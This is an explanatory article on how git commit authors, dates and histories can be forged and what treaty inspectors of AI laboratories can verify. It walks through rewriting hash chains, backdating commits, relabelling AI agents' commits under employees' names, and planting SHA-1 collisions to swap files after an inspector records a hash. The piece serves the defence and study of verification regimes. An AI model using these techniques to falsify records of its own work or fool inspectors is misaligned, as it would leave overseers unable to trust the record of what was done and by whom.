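# Forging authors and dates in git commits, and what an inspector can trust

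## What a git commit records and why inspectors would read it

Git is version-control software that most software projects use to store successive versions of their files and record who changed them and when. Each stored version is called a commit, and it names an author and a committer and gives a date for each. Git takes these names and dates from whoever makes the commit and does not check them, so anyone can forge a commit's author or date by entering another person's name or a date in the past. This weakness matters most when outsiders have to rely on the history as evidence, as inspectors would under recent proposals for checking what AI companies do.

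### Repositories, objects and refs

A git repository is a project's files together with a database of their history. The database consists of objects. Each has an object ID, a hash (in most repositories a string of 40 hexadecimal digits) that git computes from the object's type, length and contents and then uses as its name. There are four types of object:

- A blob holds the contents of one file, without the file's name.
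- A tree is a directory listing. Each entry gives a name, a mode (ordinary file, executable, subdirectory and so on) and the object ID of whatever the name stands for.
- A commit points to one tree, and so to a complete state of the project. It also contains the object IDs of its parent commits, the author and committer lines, and a message.
- An annotated tag attaches a name, a tagger, a date and a message to another object, usually a commit that the project is releasing as a numbered version.

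Objects never change, since altering one produces a different object with a different ID. A ref is a branch or tag name that points to an object and can change to point to another. The branch `main`, for instance, amounts to a small file containing the object ID of the newest commit on that branch, called its head hash. When a developer commits, git writes a new commit object and moves the ref to it. A developer can also point the ref at an older commit or at an altered replacement, and the objects don't record where the ref pointed before.

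Developers clone a project to work on it. Git copies the refs and every object they lead to, so a clone usually contains the whole history, and git treats all copies as equal. Most teams still choose one server to hold finished work. That server usually runs a forge, such as GitHub or a company's internal equivalent, which adds accounts, permissions and code review. The forge's database records which account uploaded ("pushed") a commit, when, and who approved it. These records are not part of the commit, and cloning does not copy them.

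### A commit, field by field

The *Git User's Manual*, which the git project distributes with the software, takes as its example a small documentation fix in git's own source code. The commit's object ID is 2be7fcb4764f2dbcee52635b91fedb1b3dcf7ab4, and its text is:

```
tree fb3a8bdd0ceddd019615af4d57a53f43d8cee2bf
parent 257a84d9d02e90447b149af58b271c19405edb6a
author Dave Watson <dwatson@mimvista.com> 1187576872 -0400
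committer Junio C Hamano <gitster@pobox.com> 1187591163 -0700

Fix misspelling of 'suppress' in docs

Signed-off-by: Junio C Hamano <gitster@pobox.com>
```

The tree line gives the ID of the project's top-level directory listing as it stood after the fix. A commit records the whole state of the project, not a list of changed lines. To show what changed, git compares this tree with the parent commit's tree.

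The parent line gives the ID of the previous commit. A project's first commit has no parent line, and a merge, which joins two or more branches of work, has several. Git computes each commit's ID from text that includes the parent's ID, so each ID depends on all the history behind it, and the commits form a hash chain.

The author line contains a name, an email address, a count of seconds since the start of 1970 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and an offset from UTC. Watson's count converts to 22:27:52 on 19 August 2007, on a clock four hours behind UTC. The committer line has the same layout, and Hamano's count converts to 23:26:03 that evening, on a clock seven hours behind. The counts differ by 14,291 seconds, just under four hours, although the local times are only about an hour apart.

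The message follows a blank line and is free text, including any "Signed-off-by" line. By a convention that git shares with the Linux kernel, a contributor types that line to certify a right to submit the change. The line is unrelated to cryptographic signatures.

The author is the person named as having written the change, and the committer is the person named as having put it into the repository. In most commits the two lines match. Here they differ because Hamano maintains git, and contributors email him their changes. Git's command for applying a mailed patch copies the author's name and date from the email and takes the committer's from the settings and clock of whoever runs it. The lines also differ when a developer amends a commit, copies it to another branch ("cherry-picking") or replays a series of commits on a new starting point ("rebasing"). Each operation makes a new commit with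 the original author and author date, but with the name and time of the person running the command on the committer line. A merge made with the button on GitHub's website can list GitHub as the committer. Different names or dates on the two lines are therefore ordinary and not a sign of forgery.

A commit has no field for the machine the work was done on, the account that pushed the commit, the person who reviewed it, or whether a human or a program wrote the code.

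### Proposals to inspect AI laboratories

Governments would have a reason to read commit histories if they agreed to restrict AI research as well as AI hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafts such a treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. It would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, because better algorithms would let AI systems keep improving under a fixed limit on computation.

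Tracking chips does little to detect that research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Peter Barnett's estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, researchers tend to write down their ideas and experiments, and many of those ideas end up in code.

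Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms for verifying limits on research, from whistleblower rewards to sting operations. Twelve of them concern organisations that have declared themselves to the inspectors, and three of these bear directly on code:

- AI-assisted code review. An AI screens all production and research code for signs of banned work, and passes on only the findings that matter for compliance, so that human inspectors need not see trade secrets.
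- Resident auditors. The verification authority places full-time staff inside the lab, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.
- Recordkeeping and disclosure on request. The lab keeps an auditable record of code changes, meeting notes and computing jobs, and submits selected parts when inspectors ask. As an alternative, Scher mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of the lab's code.

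Scher judges recordkeeping easier to introduce than embedded auditors and likely to meet less resistance, but weaker as evidence of compliance. An informal ranking of the twelve by costs and benefits puts code review first, auditors second and recordkeeping tenth. Scher notes that even with code review, outsiders need a way to verify that the right review happens every time it should. The reviewing AI, however good, can't find problems in code that the lab never submitted.

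*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary published in AI Frontiers two months later, is more confident. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work on site in each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to corporate communications, worklogs, code repositories and data on computer use. They could question employees and direct AI agents, including the company's own, to search the material for violations. According to the commentary, inspectors with this access could probably verify even fine-grained limits, such as a ban on autonomous AI research or restrictions on post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on bulk data.

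The two assessments conflict less than they seem to. Scher's low rating is for documents that a lab selects and hands over, whereas whole-lab inspection puts people in the building and gives them access to nearly everything. But the inspectors would still depend on logs and repositories that the company runs. The commentary's comparison with arms control is therefore weaker than it looks. It argues that because American and Russian inspectors counted warheads by hand, inspectors can "certainly" check worklogs. But an inspector counting warheads sees the warheads themselves, while an inspector reading a worklog or a commit sees text that the lab's own machines produced. Read-only access prevents the inspector from changing that text, but the lab can still change it.

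All of this is still only proposed. Scher says some of the 28 mechanisms are not yet ready to implement, and Scher and colleagues conceded that the political will for their treaty did not exist. AI Frontiers treats political will as the only thing missing.

### Counts of code changes as evidence

Figures on how much AI research is done by AI already serve as evidence in public argument, and some of them come from code histories. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components were becoming automated with humans still involved. *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*, an article on the Turkish technology site Tamindir, reports its best-known figure, that 11.9% of code changes at Google DeepMind in September 2026 had very little human involvement.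 The remaining 88% or so needed a person to steer or contribute. AI still wrote more than 75% of the production code, which is possible because a person can direct a change that an AI types.

The 88% depends on a rule for deciding how much human involvement each change had. Tamindir does not give that rule, say how many changes were counted, or identify the logs behind the figure. Outsiders cannot recount the changes because they are in Google's private code store. They may not be git commits, since Google engineers Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg wrote in 2016 that the company kept most of its code in an in-house system called Piper.

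The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, followed about eleven weeks of access to the company, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier rate, though the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The records Infobae lists are data on training and computing power, results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that a narrower estimate of 1.9 times is based on benchmark scores. In informal polls, employees also said that AI made them up to 12 times as fast, which METR regarded as very weak evidence.

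Commit history does not appear in these lists or in the statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. But the lists are incomplete, and most of the evidence that METR found most useful is unpublished because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them, arguing that the details would show competitors how to go faster. The case for inspecting a company's internal records is still strong. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared a risk report Anthropic had published in August with a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration.

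Anthropic has reported from its code history that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The inference assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with it. Anthropic itself said that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, as The Decoder reported. METR (2026) mentioned in February that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had authored roughly 4% of commits on GitHub. That count presumably relies on the labels that commits carry, which whoever makes a commit can add or remove.

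So far nobody has had much to gain from falsifying such labels. That would change under a treaty, or under the rule OpenAI asks for in *Research acceleration*, which would require labs to track and publicly report how much AI is speeding up AI development. A lab under a ban on autonomous research could put employees' names on its agents' commits. It could also backdate work done after the ban took effect.

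### The assumed adversary and the inspector's questions

Suppose the lab is willing to lie and controls everything the record depends on. It holds every copy of the repository, so inspectors have no outside clone to compare. It runs the forge, and its administrators can edit the database of accounts, pushes and approvals. It sets the clocks that git takes its dates from. It also holds the private keys its staff use to sign commits, so it can sign anything in any employee's name.

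This is a harsher assumption than Scher makes about established AI companies, which the paper describes as generally law-abiding. It also differs greatly from the conditions in which git was developed. Thousands of strangers hold clones of the Linux kernel's repository, so an altered history would conflict with their copies the next time they updated. Outsiders don't hold clones of a private lab's code. The assumption is useful because a check that works against a lab with all these powers also works against a careless lab, or against a single employee acting without the lab's help. Some checks that fail against the whole lab will still catch that employee.

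An inspector who sits down in front of such a repository has four questions about it:

- Has the record been altered? The lab may have replaced old commits with new versions before the inspector arrived, and the replacements would look like any other commits.
- Is it complete? Banned work could be on a branch that the lab deleted, or in a repository that it never mentioned.
- Who made each change? The author line would contain Dave Watson's name whether Watson, a colleague or an AI agent had written the fix.
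- When did they make it? The only dates in the commit are two ten-digit numbers, and anyone who can run git can choose both.

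## Recomputing the hash chain and seeing which changes it reveals

An inspector who suspects that a lab has altered old commits can start by recomputing the object IDs. The rule for computing them is public, so the inspector can do this on a separate machine with software the lab did not supply. Recomputing reveals accidental damage and edits that did not update every affected ID. If the lab replaced an old commit and then recomputed every later ID, the check will miss the change unless someone kept an ID from before it.

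### How git computes an object ID

Git puts a short header in front of an object's contents and hashes the two together:

```
object ID = hash(type, space, length in bytes, zero byte, contents)
```

The type is the word `blob`, `tree`, `commit` or `tag`. The length is a decimal number, and the zero byte ends the header. Most repositories use the hash function SHA-1, which turns an input of any length into 160 bits, or 40 hexadecimal digits. Git also supports the newer SHA-256, with the same header and longer IDs.

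*Pro Git*, a textbook available on the git project's website, works through a blob whose contents are `what is up, doc?`. That is 16 bytes, so the header is `blob 16` and a zero byte. Any program that computes SHA-1 will produce the ID, with no need for git:

```
$ printf 'blob 16\000what is up, doc?' | sha1sum
bd9dbf5aae1a3862dd1526723246b20206e5fc37  -
```

A blob doesn't include the file's name. The online git tutorial *Secrets Revealed* demonstrates that a file containing the word "sweet" and a line break has the blob ID aa823728ea7d592acc69b36875a482cdf3fd5c8d whatever its name. Renaming the file changes the tree's ID but not the blob's.

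A small change to the contents produces an unrelated ID. In another of the book's examples, a file containing `version 1` has the ID 83baae61804e65cc73a7201a7252750c76066a30, and changing the contents to `version 2` gives the ID 1f7a7a472abf3dd9643fd615f6da379c4acb3e3a. The two IDs match in four of 40 positions, about as many as expected by chance.

Commits follow the same rule. A programmer who goes by the name masak recomputed the ID of a real one from 2012, as masak, in *How is git commit sha1 formed*, describes. The text of the commit breaks down as follows:

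| Part of the commit | Contents | Bytes, with line break |
|---|---|---|
| Tree line | ID beginning 9bedf678 | 46 |
| Parent line | ID beginning de1eaf51 | 48 |
| Author line | jnthn, 1334500503 +0200 | 48 |
| Committer line | jnthn, 1334500545 +0200 | 51 |
| Blank line | | 1 |
| Message | three short sentences on one line | 133 |
| Total | | 327 |

The header is therefore `commit 327` and a zero byte. Hashing the header and the text together gives d6cd1e2bd19e03a81132a23b2025920577f84e37, the ID that git shows for this commit.

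The calculation doesn't use random numbers or read the clock, so the only times that affect it are those written on the author and committer lines. In a comment under masak's explanation, a reader posted a script that sets both dates by hand and gets the same commit ID on every run. A commit made today with dates from 2020 is therefore identical to one made in 2020 with the same text, and has the same ID.

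### Changing one digit in a chain of five commits

Suppose a branch has five commits, with object IDs A to E. The lab wants the second commit to look older, perhaps because its real date falls after a ban on that kind of work took effect. Lowering the third digit of the commit's ten-digit timestamp by one moves the date back by ten million seconds, or nearly 116 days.

The lab can't just edit the stored commit, because its contents would no longer match its name. It has to write a new commit with the altered date, which gets a new ID, B′. That is still not enough. The third commit contains B on its parent line, so anyone who follows the chain back from E arrives at the original second commit. The lab needs a new third commit that contains B′, and this changes the third commit's ID as well. The same thing happens at every later step:

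| Commit | Change to its text | Old ID | New ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A | A |
| 2 | one digit of the date | B | B′ |
| 3 | parent line, from B to B′ | C | C′ |
| 4 | parent line, from C to C′ | D | D′ |
| 5 | parent line, from D to D′ | E | E′ |

Finally, the lab points the branch at E′. The first commit keeps its ID because a commit contains its parents' IDs, not its children's. All five commits still point to the same trees, so the files are unchanged. The names, messages and other dates are also the same.

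Git's integrity checker, `git fsck`, recomputes the hash of every object and compares it with the object's name. It also checks that each object has the right format and that every object it refers to exists. These checks would catch a half-finished forgery. If the lab had edited the second commit in place, its hash would not match its name, and if the lab had deleted B without replacing the third commit, the third commit's parent line would refer to a missing object.

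The finished forgery passes `git fsck`. B′ is the correct hash of the altered commit, C′ is the correct hash of a commit that contains B′, and so on to the end of the branch. The date is a well-formed number, and `git fsck` cannot check whether it is true. When git was about ten days old, the kernel developer Ingo Molnar sent an email about a related attack that shows a reviewer harmless code while something worse enters the database. Molnar (2005) wrote that the database would stay consistent with itself, so neither fsck nor people importing the repository would detect the attack.

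Two kinds of leftover could still reveal the rewrite. The old commits B to E stay in the lab's database until git's cleanup deletes them, and `git fsck` can list such unused objects. But the lab can run the cleanup immediately, and an ordinary clone omits them anyway. Developers also cite earlier commits by ID in their commit messages, for example when they undo one, and after a rewrite those IDs would not match any commit in the new history. But git-filter-repo, a program for rewriting history, updates them by default.

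### The cost of rewriting

Changing the date of an early commit in a long history means making a new version of every commit that descends from it. A million commits of about 300 bytes each would be about 300 megabytes of text to hash. One processor core can compute SHA-1 at 200 megabytes a second or more, so the hashing takes a second or two. Compressing the new commits and writing them to disk takes longer, but the whole job takes minutes at most.

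Real commits can be longer. GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.54.0?* (2026) reports that git's own repository has about 84,000 commits totaling 57.5 MiB, an average of about 718 bytes each. Hashing a million commits of that length would take about four seconds.

Altering a file in an old commit takes more computation than altering a date. The lab needs a new blob and, for each later commit that still contains the altered file, new trees for the directories that lead to it. But all versions of all files and directories in git's repository, together with its commits, total only 7.46 GiB, which the same processor core could hash in about 40 seconds. Making the altered code fit with later changes to the same lines is harder. Names and dates are the easiest to falsify because they never cause such conflicts.

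Proof-of-work blockchains such as Bitcoin use a similar chain of hashes, but extending it takes a lot of computation. A Bitcoin block is valid only if its hash is below a target value, and the computers that make blocks have to try an enormous number of variants to find one that qualifies. Someone who alters an old block has to repeat the search for that block and every later one, while everyone else keeps adding to the original chain. Git accepts any hash, so altering a commit requires no such search.

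Rewriting commits also takes the user little effort. The long-standing command `git rebase -i` opens a list of commits for the user to reorder, edit or delete. In April 2026, Git 2.54 added an experimental command, `git history`, that makes the simpler edits in one step. `git history reword` changes the message of an old commit, and `git history split` divides a commit in two. The versions released in June and September added `fixup` and `drop`. `fixup` puts new changes into an old commit and by default keeps its message and author. GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.56.0?* (2026) shows that `drop` deletes a commit with a one-line command.

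In each case git also replaces the later commits and, by default, moves every local branch that contains them. According to git's manual page for the command, most of these edits work in a bare repository. Servers use this kind of repository, which has a database but no working files, so an administrator could make the edit directly on the lab's forge.

The new command is meant to let developers tidy their work before others review it, not to help them forge commits. It has no option for changing an author or a date, and GitHub's *Highlights from Git 2.54* (2026) explains that it does not work on histories with merges or make edits that would cause a conflict. Because git's makers treat rewriting as a normal part of the job, signs of it in a lab's repository are not suspicious on their own.

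### What an earlier hash proves

Only someone who knows that the branch used to end in E can tell that it was rewritten. Git's history is therefore tamper-evident only to someone who compares the repository with a hash recorded earlier.

A single recorded hash covers a commit and all its ancestors. Suppose an inspector writes down E in March and returns in June, when the branch has grown to nine commits. If E is still among the ancestors of the newest commit, the first five commits are exactly as they were in March, including every byte of every file. To check this, the inspector needs only the 40 digits recorded in March, not a copy of the code from that time.

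If E is no longer in the branch, the lab has rewritten or replaced some of the branch's history. The hash doesn't show what the lab changed, or why. But the inspector can demand commit E, along with its full history and files, and recompute the hashes to check that they are the originals. Comparing the two versions then shows what changed. An inspector who had kept a full clone could make that comparison without asking the lab for the originals.

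The inspector can't use a recorded hash to check later commits or branches it doesn't lead to. The hash also doesn't show that the contents are true. If the lab falsified a date in February, the hash from March preserves the false date. The inspector therefore has to collect hashes before the lab has a reason to lie about the commits they cover.

The chain also shows the order of commits without relying on their dates. Commit 3 contains B, the ID of commit 2, and nobody can know B until the text of commit 2 is complete, provided that SHA-1 withstands attack. Commit 3 must therefore be newer, even if its date is earlier. A merge is likewise newer than all the commits it joins. The chain does not show the order of two commits on separate branches, since neither contains the other's ID.

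This is the order in which someone made the commit objects now in the repository, which may differ from the order in which people did the work. In the rewritten chain, B′ came before C′ and C′ before D′, but a script could have made all of them within a second, years after the original commits. Developers can also reorder their changes when they rebase. The order also doesn't show how much time passed between two neighbouring commits, which could be a second or a decade.

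### Rewritten commits in the Linux kernel, 2025

On 31 May 2025 Kees Cook, who maintains security-hardening code in the Linux kernel, sent a pull request to Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux and git. A pull request is an email asking Torvalds to merge a branch into the main kernel repository. This one contained only four commits, according to Corbet (2025), in *Hardening fixes lead to hard questions*. But Torvalds found that they sat on top of several thousand rewritten commits, which looked like existing kernel history but had the wrong IDs. One was a merge that named Torvalds as author and committer and had an ID beginning f8b59a0f90a2. Torvalds had made that merge, but the real one's ID begins 9d230d500b0e.

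Torvalds could recognise the fake because he had the original in his own repository. One of Corbet's readers pointed out that the pull request gave f8b59a0f90a2 as the commit that Cook's changes started from. This should be a commit that the recipient already has, but Torvalds had no commit with that ID. Git identifies commits only by ID, so a comparison of the two branches would have listed every rewritten commit as new.

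Torvalds accused Cook of altering the branch maliciously and asked Konstantin Ryabitsev, who administers the kernel.org servers, to disable Cook's account. Ryabitsev did so. Cook (2025) replied that he had no idea what had happened and suggested that a failing disk had damaged the files.

The committer lines made the rewrite look deliberate. An ordinary rebase would have put Cook's name on them, but they still had the original committers' names. In a second email that evening, Torvalds (2025) counted 330 merges that falsely named him as author and committer, and more than 6,000 other rewritten commits in other people's names. He ruled out disk corruption because somebody or something had done real work to recreate so many commits.

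Torvalds compared one of the fakes with its original and found them identical except that the fake lacked some signature data. When he merges a signed tag, git copies the tag and its signature into the merge commit. Removing that text changes the ID of the merge and of every later commit, as in the chain of five.

Cook found the cause that night, using the reflog, git's local record of where each ref has pointed. The culprit was b4, a program Ryabitsev maintains that helps kernel developers handle patches sent by email. Cook had asked it to add one line to a commit message, recording that a colleague, Marco Elver, had approved the change. When Cook repeated the command on an intact copy of the branch, the newest commits changed like this:

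| Commit, oldest first | ID before | ID after |
|---|---|---|
| Torvalds's merge of driver code | 9d230d500b0e | f8b59a0f90a2 |
| Wi-Fi fix | b9dbd69a32e3 | 50d526235542 |
| Integer-overflow setting (the one to edit) | 8c2bb7d12601 | 2e058d249588 |
| Compiler warning setting | b080c44c4d69 | 650370e9729c |
| Fix to cryptography code | 9a7d4e791037 | b68e360e9673 |
| Temporary duplicate | 62329e859b25 | bd31653e0d81 |

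The edit should have changed the IDs of the third commit and the three after it. The first two changed as well because b4 had run git-filter-repo on a much longer stretch of history, and the old merges lost their signature data in the process. B4 had printed a warning that it was looking at 39 commits, but Cook overlooked it the first time. Git-filter-repo reported writing the new history in 3.28 seconds. If that covers all the commits Torvalds counted, it processed about 1,900 a second and would take roughly nine minutes to process a million.

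The second run produced the same IDs as the first. Because f8b59a0f90a2 depends on everything behind it, the match shows that the faulty history was what the tool makes from the genuine one, and that nobody had added code to it by hand. Ryabitsev (2025) said he was "100% convinced" that Cook had meant no harm and restored the account on 1 June. Torvalds merged a corrected request the same day.

So Torvalds was right that the commits were fakes but wrong about the motive. The hashes could show only that the commits were fakes. To determine the motive, the developers needed Cook's reflog, the list of commands Cook had typed, and a repeat of the accident, all of which depended on Cook's cooperation.

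The false committer lines came from git-filter-repo, which Ryabitsev said is "working as designed" when it keeps the old committer information. Torvalds objected to any tool that does this. He argued that naming someone else as author gives that person credit, but naming someone else as committer or keeping the old committer date is lying. Ryabitsev's planned fix, which Cook quotes, would limit b4 to the unbroken run of recent commits that the current user had committed. This would protect honest users from accidents, but anyone who wants to keep false committer lines can still run git-filter-repo directly.

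The same thing had happened earlier to another kernel maintainer, Christian Brauner (2025), who reported that b4 had rewritten his history several times. He usually caught it by doing a trial merge before sending work out, but the most recent time, a colleague noticed a problem with the branches they shared. Cook, too, first noticed trouble when merges kept failing. In all these cases, the rewritten branch worked normally until it was used alongside a copy of the original history.

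### Altered histories in 111 million public repositories

Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, makes it possible to look for such rewrites on a large scale because it visits public repositories repeatedly and keeps what it finds each time, even if the owner later replaces it. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, at the software-engineering conference ASE 2025) compared successive visits to 111 million git repositories. It counted a history as altered if at least one commit from an earlier visit was missing at the next.

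They found altered histories in 1,218,547 repositories, or 1.10%. The changes began at 8.7 million commits and led to 12.5 billion alterations across all branches, presumably because each change gave new IDs to every commit after it.

Much of this is routine, because 37.6% of the alterations were on branches for proposed changes, which developers often tidy before merging. Main branches, which people expect to stay fixed, accounted for 11.4%. Some owners had removed passwords or private keys published by mistake. In 32,169 repositories, the owners had altered licence files in the history of a main branch, which can make it hard for new users to find the software under its old terms.

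The changes most like the forgeries an inspector would worry about altered only the metadata. In 13.3% of the 8.7 million starting points, the replacement commit had exactly the same files but different metadata. Of these 1.16 million commits, 74% had a new committer date, 66% a new author date and 57% a different author name or email address. Rapaport and colleagues do not say how many of the new values were false. Git automatically updates the committer date when someone amends a commit in the normal way, so a large share of these changes is probably innocent. The metadata comparison excluded commits whose files had also changed, so the real number of altered names and dates is higher.

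Alterations were more common in popular repositories. Among GitHub projects with at most one star, which is similar to a bookmark, 0.3% had an altered history, against 3.4% of those with 100 to 999 stars. Rapaport and colleagues take this as a sign that rewriting is not typical of neglected projects. Busy projects also have more commits to alter, and the archive may visit them more often and so detect more changes.

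The overall figure of 1.10% is probably too low. If someone makes and replaces commits between two of the archive's visits, the archive misses that rewrite, and it records several rewrites between visits as one. The study also excluded 199 million repositories and packages that the archive had visited fewer than two times, since there was nothing to compare.

Rapaport and colleagues point out that almost nobody else can notice the alteration. To notice it, a user must have kept a copy from before the alteration and then update the same branch from the altered repository. Someone who makes a fresh clone sees only the new version. Rapaport and colleagues have published a tool, GitHistorian, that warns developers about altered repositories by looking them up in data from the Software Heritage archive. But Software Heritage archives public code, so it has no earlier copy of a lab's private repository,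 and an inspector on a first visit has only the fresh clone.

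## Whether SHA-1 and SHA-256 can bear the weight

A recorded hash shows that a history is unchanged only if the lab can't produce a different history with the same hash. Most git repositories use SHA-1, and since 2017 researchers have been able to make pairs of files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest lab can therefore prepare two versions of a file in advance and switch between them after an inspector has recorded the hash. But it can't alter a commit that it made honestly without changing the hash, because no known attack can make new content match an existing SHA-1 hash.

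### Collisions and second preimages

A collision is two different inputs with the same hash, both chosen by the attacker. A second preimage is an input with the same hash as a different input that is already fixed.

Second preimages are much harder to find than collisions. With an ideal 160-bit hash function, an attacker has to try about 2<sup>160</sup> inputs to match one particular hash, but only about 2<sup>80</sup> to find any two inputs with the same hash, because each new input can match any of the earlier ones. For the same reason, a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday.

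An intruder who wants to replace a commit on the lab's server needs a second preimage, because the original commit is already there. A lab also needs one to change the date of a commit it made before anyone proposed an inspection. SHA mbles, the website of the researchers behind a 2020 attack on SHA-1, says that finding an input for a given hash, a closely related problem, remained out of reach.

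A lab that plans ahead needs only a collision:

1. In February the lab makes two versions of a file, one harmless and one containing banned work, with the same blob ID.
2. It commits the file. The tree contains only the blob's ID, so the tree and the commit are the same whichever version the lab stores.
3. In March an inspector records the head hash.
4. In June the lab shows the inspector the harmless version, having used the other one in between. Every object ID matches.

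To compare the files byte by byte, an inspector would need to have kept a full copy in March, not just the 40 digits. The lab, however, has to choose the alternative in February.

### Attacks on SHA-1 since 2017

SHA-1 processes its input in blocks of 64 bytes. It mixes each block into a 160-bit internal state in 80 steps, and the state after the last block is the hash. In 2017 Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, in *The first collision for full SHA-1*, published an attack known as SHAttered. Both of their files start with the same text, P. Two blocks that differ between the files come next. The first block creates a small difference between the internal states, and the second cancels it. The states are then equal, so the files still collide if the attacker adds the same ending, S, to both:

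```
SHA-1(P, M1, M2, S) = SHA-1(P, M1', M2', S)
```

The researchers used this to make two PDFs that display different pictures. The files differ only within those two blocks, which total 128 bytes. Each file contains the data for both pictures, and the differing bytes determine which one appears. The same trick would work with a program that chooses between two behaviours by checking one of those bytes, but a reviewer could find both behaviours in either version.

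The two PDFs get different blob IDs in git because git hashes a header before the contents, so the colliding blocks no longer start from the internal state they were made for. This is little protection, since an attacker can include the header in the prefix P and run the collision search again.

A chosen-prefix collision is more useful to a forger because the two files can start with different text. Leurent and Peyrin produced the first one for SHA-1 in *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (2020). They made two keys for PGP, a system for signing and encrypting messages, that had different owners but certificates with the same hash. A signature vouching for one key was therefore also valid for the other. The same attack could produce two git commits with different authors and dates but the same hash.

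But both versions need a stretch of random-looking data after the part that differs. Leurent and Peyrin's attack used nine blocks and part of a tenth, or roughly 600 bytes. That much gibberish would stand out in a commit message or source code but be much harder to notice in an image or a file of model weights.

Romailler (2025), in *How many RTX 5090 do you need to find a SHA-1 collision*, estimated what the 2020 attacks would cost on newer graphics processors (GPUs):

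| Attack | SHA-1 operations | Computing time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAttered, 2017 | 2<sup>63.1</sup> | 6,500 CPU-years and 100 GPU-years | not given |
| Ordinary collision, 2020 | 2<sup>61.2</sup> | 22 GPU-years | $11,000 (estimate) |
| Chosen-prefix collision, 2020 | 2<sup>63.4</sup> | 99 GPU-years | $45,000 (estimate); $75,000 paid |
| Ordinary collision, 2025 estimate | as in 2020 | 1.61 GPU-years | under $12,000, rented |
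| Chosen-prefix collision, 2025 estimate | as in 2020 | 5.6 GPU-years | about $9,000, bought |

The 2020 times are for an Nvidia GTX 970 and the 2025 times are for an RTX 5090, both made for gaming PCs. Leurent and Peyrin paid more than their estimate because rental prices were higher then and they lost some time preparing the attack, which ran for two months on 900 GPUs.

"SHA-1 is a Shambles" forecast that a chosen-prefix collision would cost less than $10,000 by 2025. This turned out to be true only for an attacker who can wait nearly three years, the time two RTX 5090s would need. The cards at list price, plus electricity, come to about $9,000. At the rental prices Romailler found for an ordinary collision, a chosen-prefix collision would cost up to about $42,000.

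None of these sums would deter an AI lab, which already has the GPUs. Ten thousand cards as fast as the RTX 5090 could do the work in about five hours. A lab could also build special-purpose chips. According to *On the Cost of ASIC Hardware Crackers*, a cluster costing a few million dollars could produce chosen-prefix collisions in a day or even a minute.

### Git's collision detection

Git computes SHA-1 hashes with a library by Marc Stevens and the cryptographer Daniel Shumow that looks for signs of these attacks as it runs. The known attacks work only with particular patterns of difference between the two files. For each block, the library works out what the matching block in the other file would be under each pattern, then checks whether the pair would behave as the attack requires. If so, git stops with an error.

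The library can detect a collision from either of the two files alone. An inspector who recorded only the head hash in March could therefore still catch the swap in June by cloning the repository with a version of git that includes this detection. Leurent and Peyrin confirmed that the library detects their attack.

A related technique was used to analyze Flame, espionage software found in the Middle East in 2012. Flame had a forged signature that let it pass as a Windows update. Stevens and colleagues describe how analyzing one file from the colliding pair proved that Flame's makers had used a secret chosen-prefix attack on MD5, an older hash function. The case shows that well-funded attackers may have methods that cryptographers haven't published. An attack on SHA-1 that used new patterns of difference could get past git's library.

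So could a collision found by trial alone, which needn't follow any pattern. At the speed Romailler gives for the RTX 5090, finding one would take about 700,000 GPU-years, or more than eight months on a million cards. This is out of reach for nearly everyone, but perhaps not for the largest AI companies if they stopped most of their other work.

The detection also depends on the software that computes the hash. The ordinary `sha1sum` program doesn't detect collisions, so an inspector who uses it to recompute object IDs will get the expected hash for either version of a colliding file. Git can also be compiled with a different SHA-1 library. Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Source Control*, reports that the latest Git for Windows has a setting for choosing among three SHA-1 implementations. All three detect collisions, but a lab could install a build of Git that doesn't.

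The inspector should therefore use a separate build of git, on a machine the lab doesn't control, and keep it up to date, because a hostile repository can attack the software that reads it. Help Net Security's *Git fixes six vulnerabilities, including code execution during recursive clones* (2026) describes flaws that git's developers fixed in November. One let a malicious repository run code on the machine of anyone who cloned it with its submodules (other repositories nested inside it). An inspector with an unpatched git could lose control of the independent machine.

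### The safety margin of SHA-256

SHA-256 produces hashes of 256 bits, so finding a collision by trial takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, about 280 trillion (2<sup>48</sup>) times as many as for SHA-1. SHA-256 mixes each block in 64 steps. Cryptographers measure their progress by attacking versions with fewer steps, and in 2026 they made the first advances in more than a decade.

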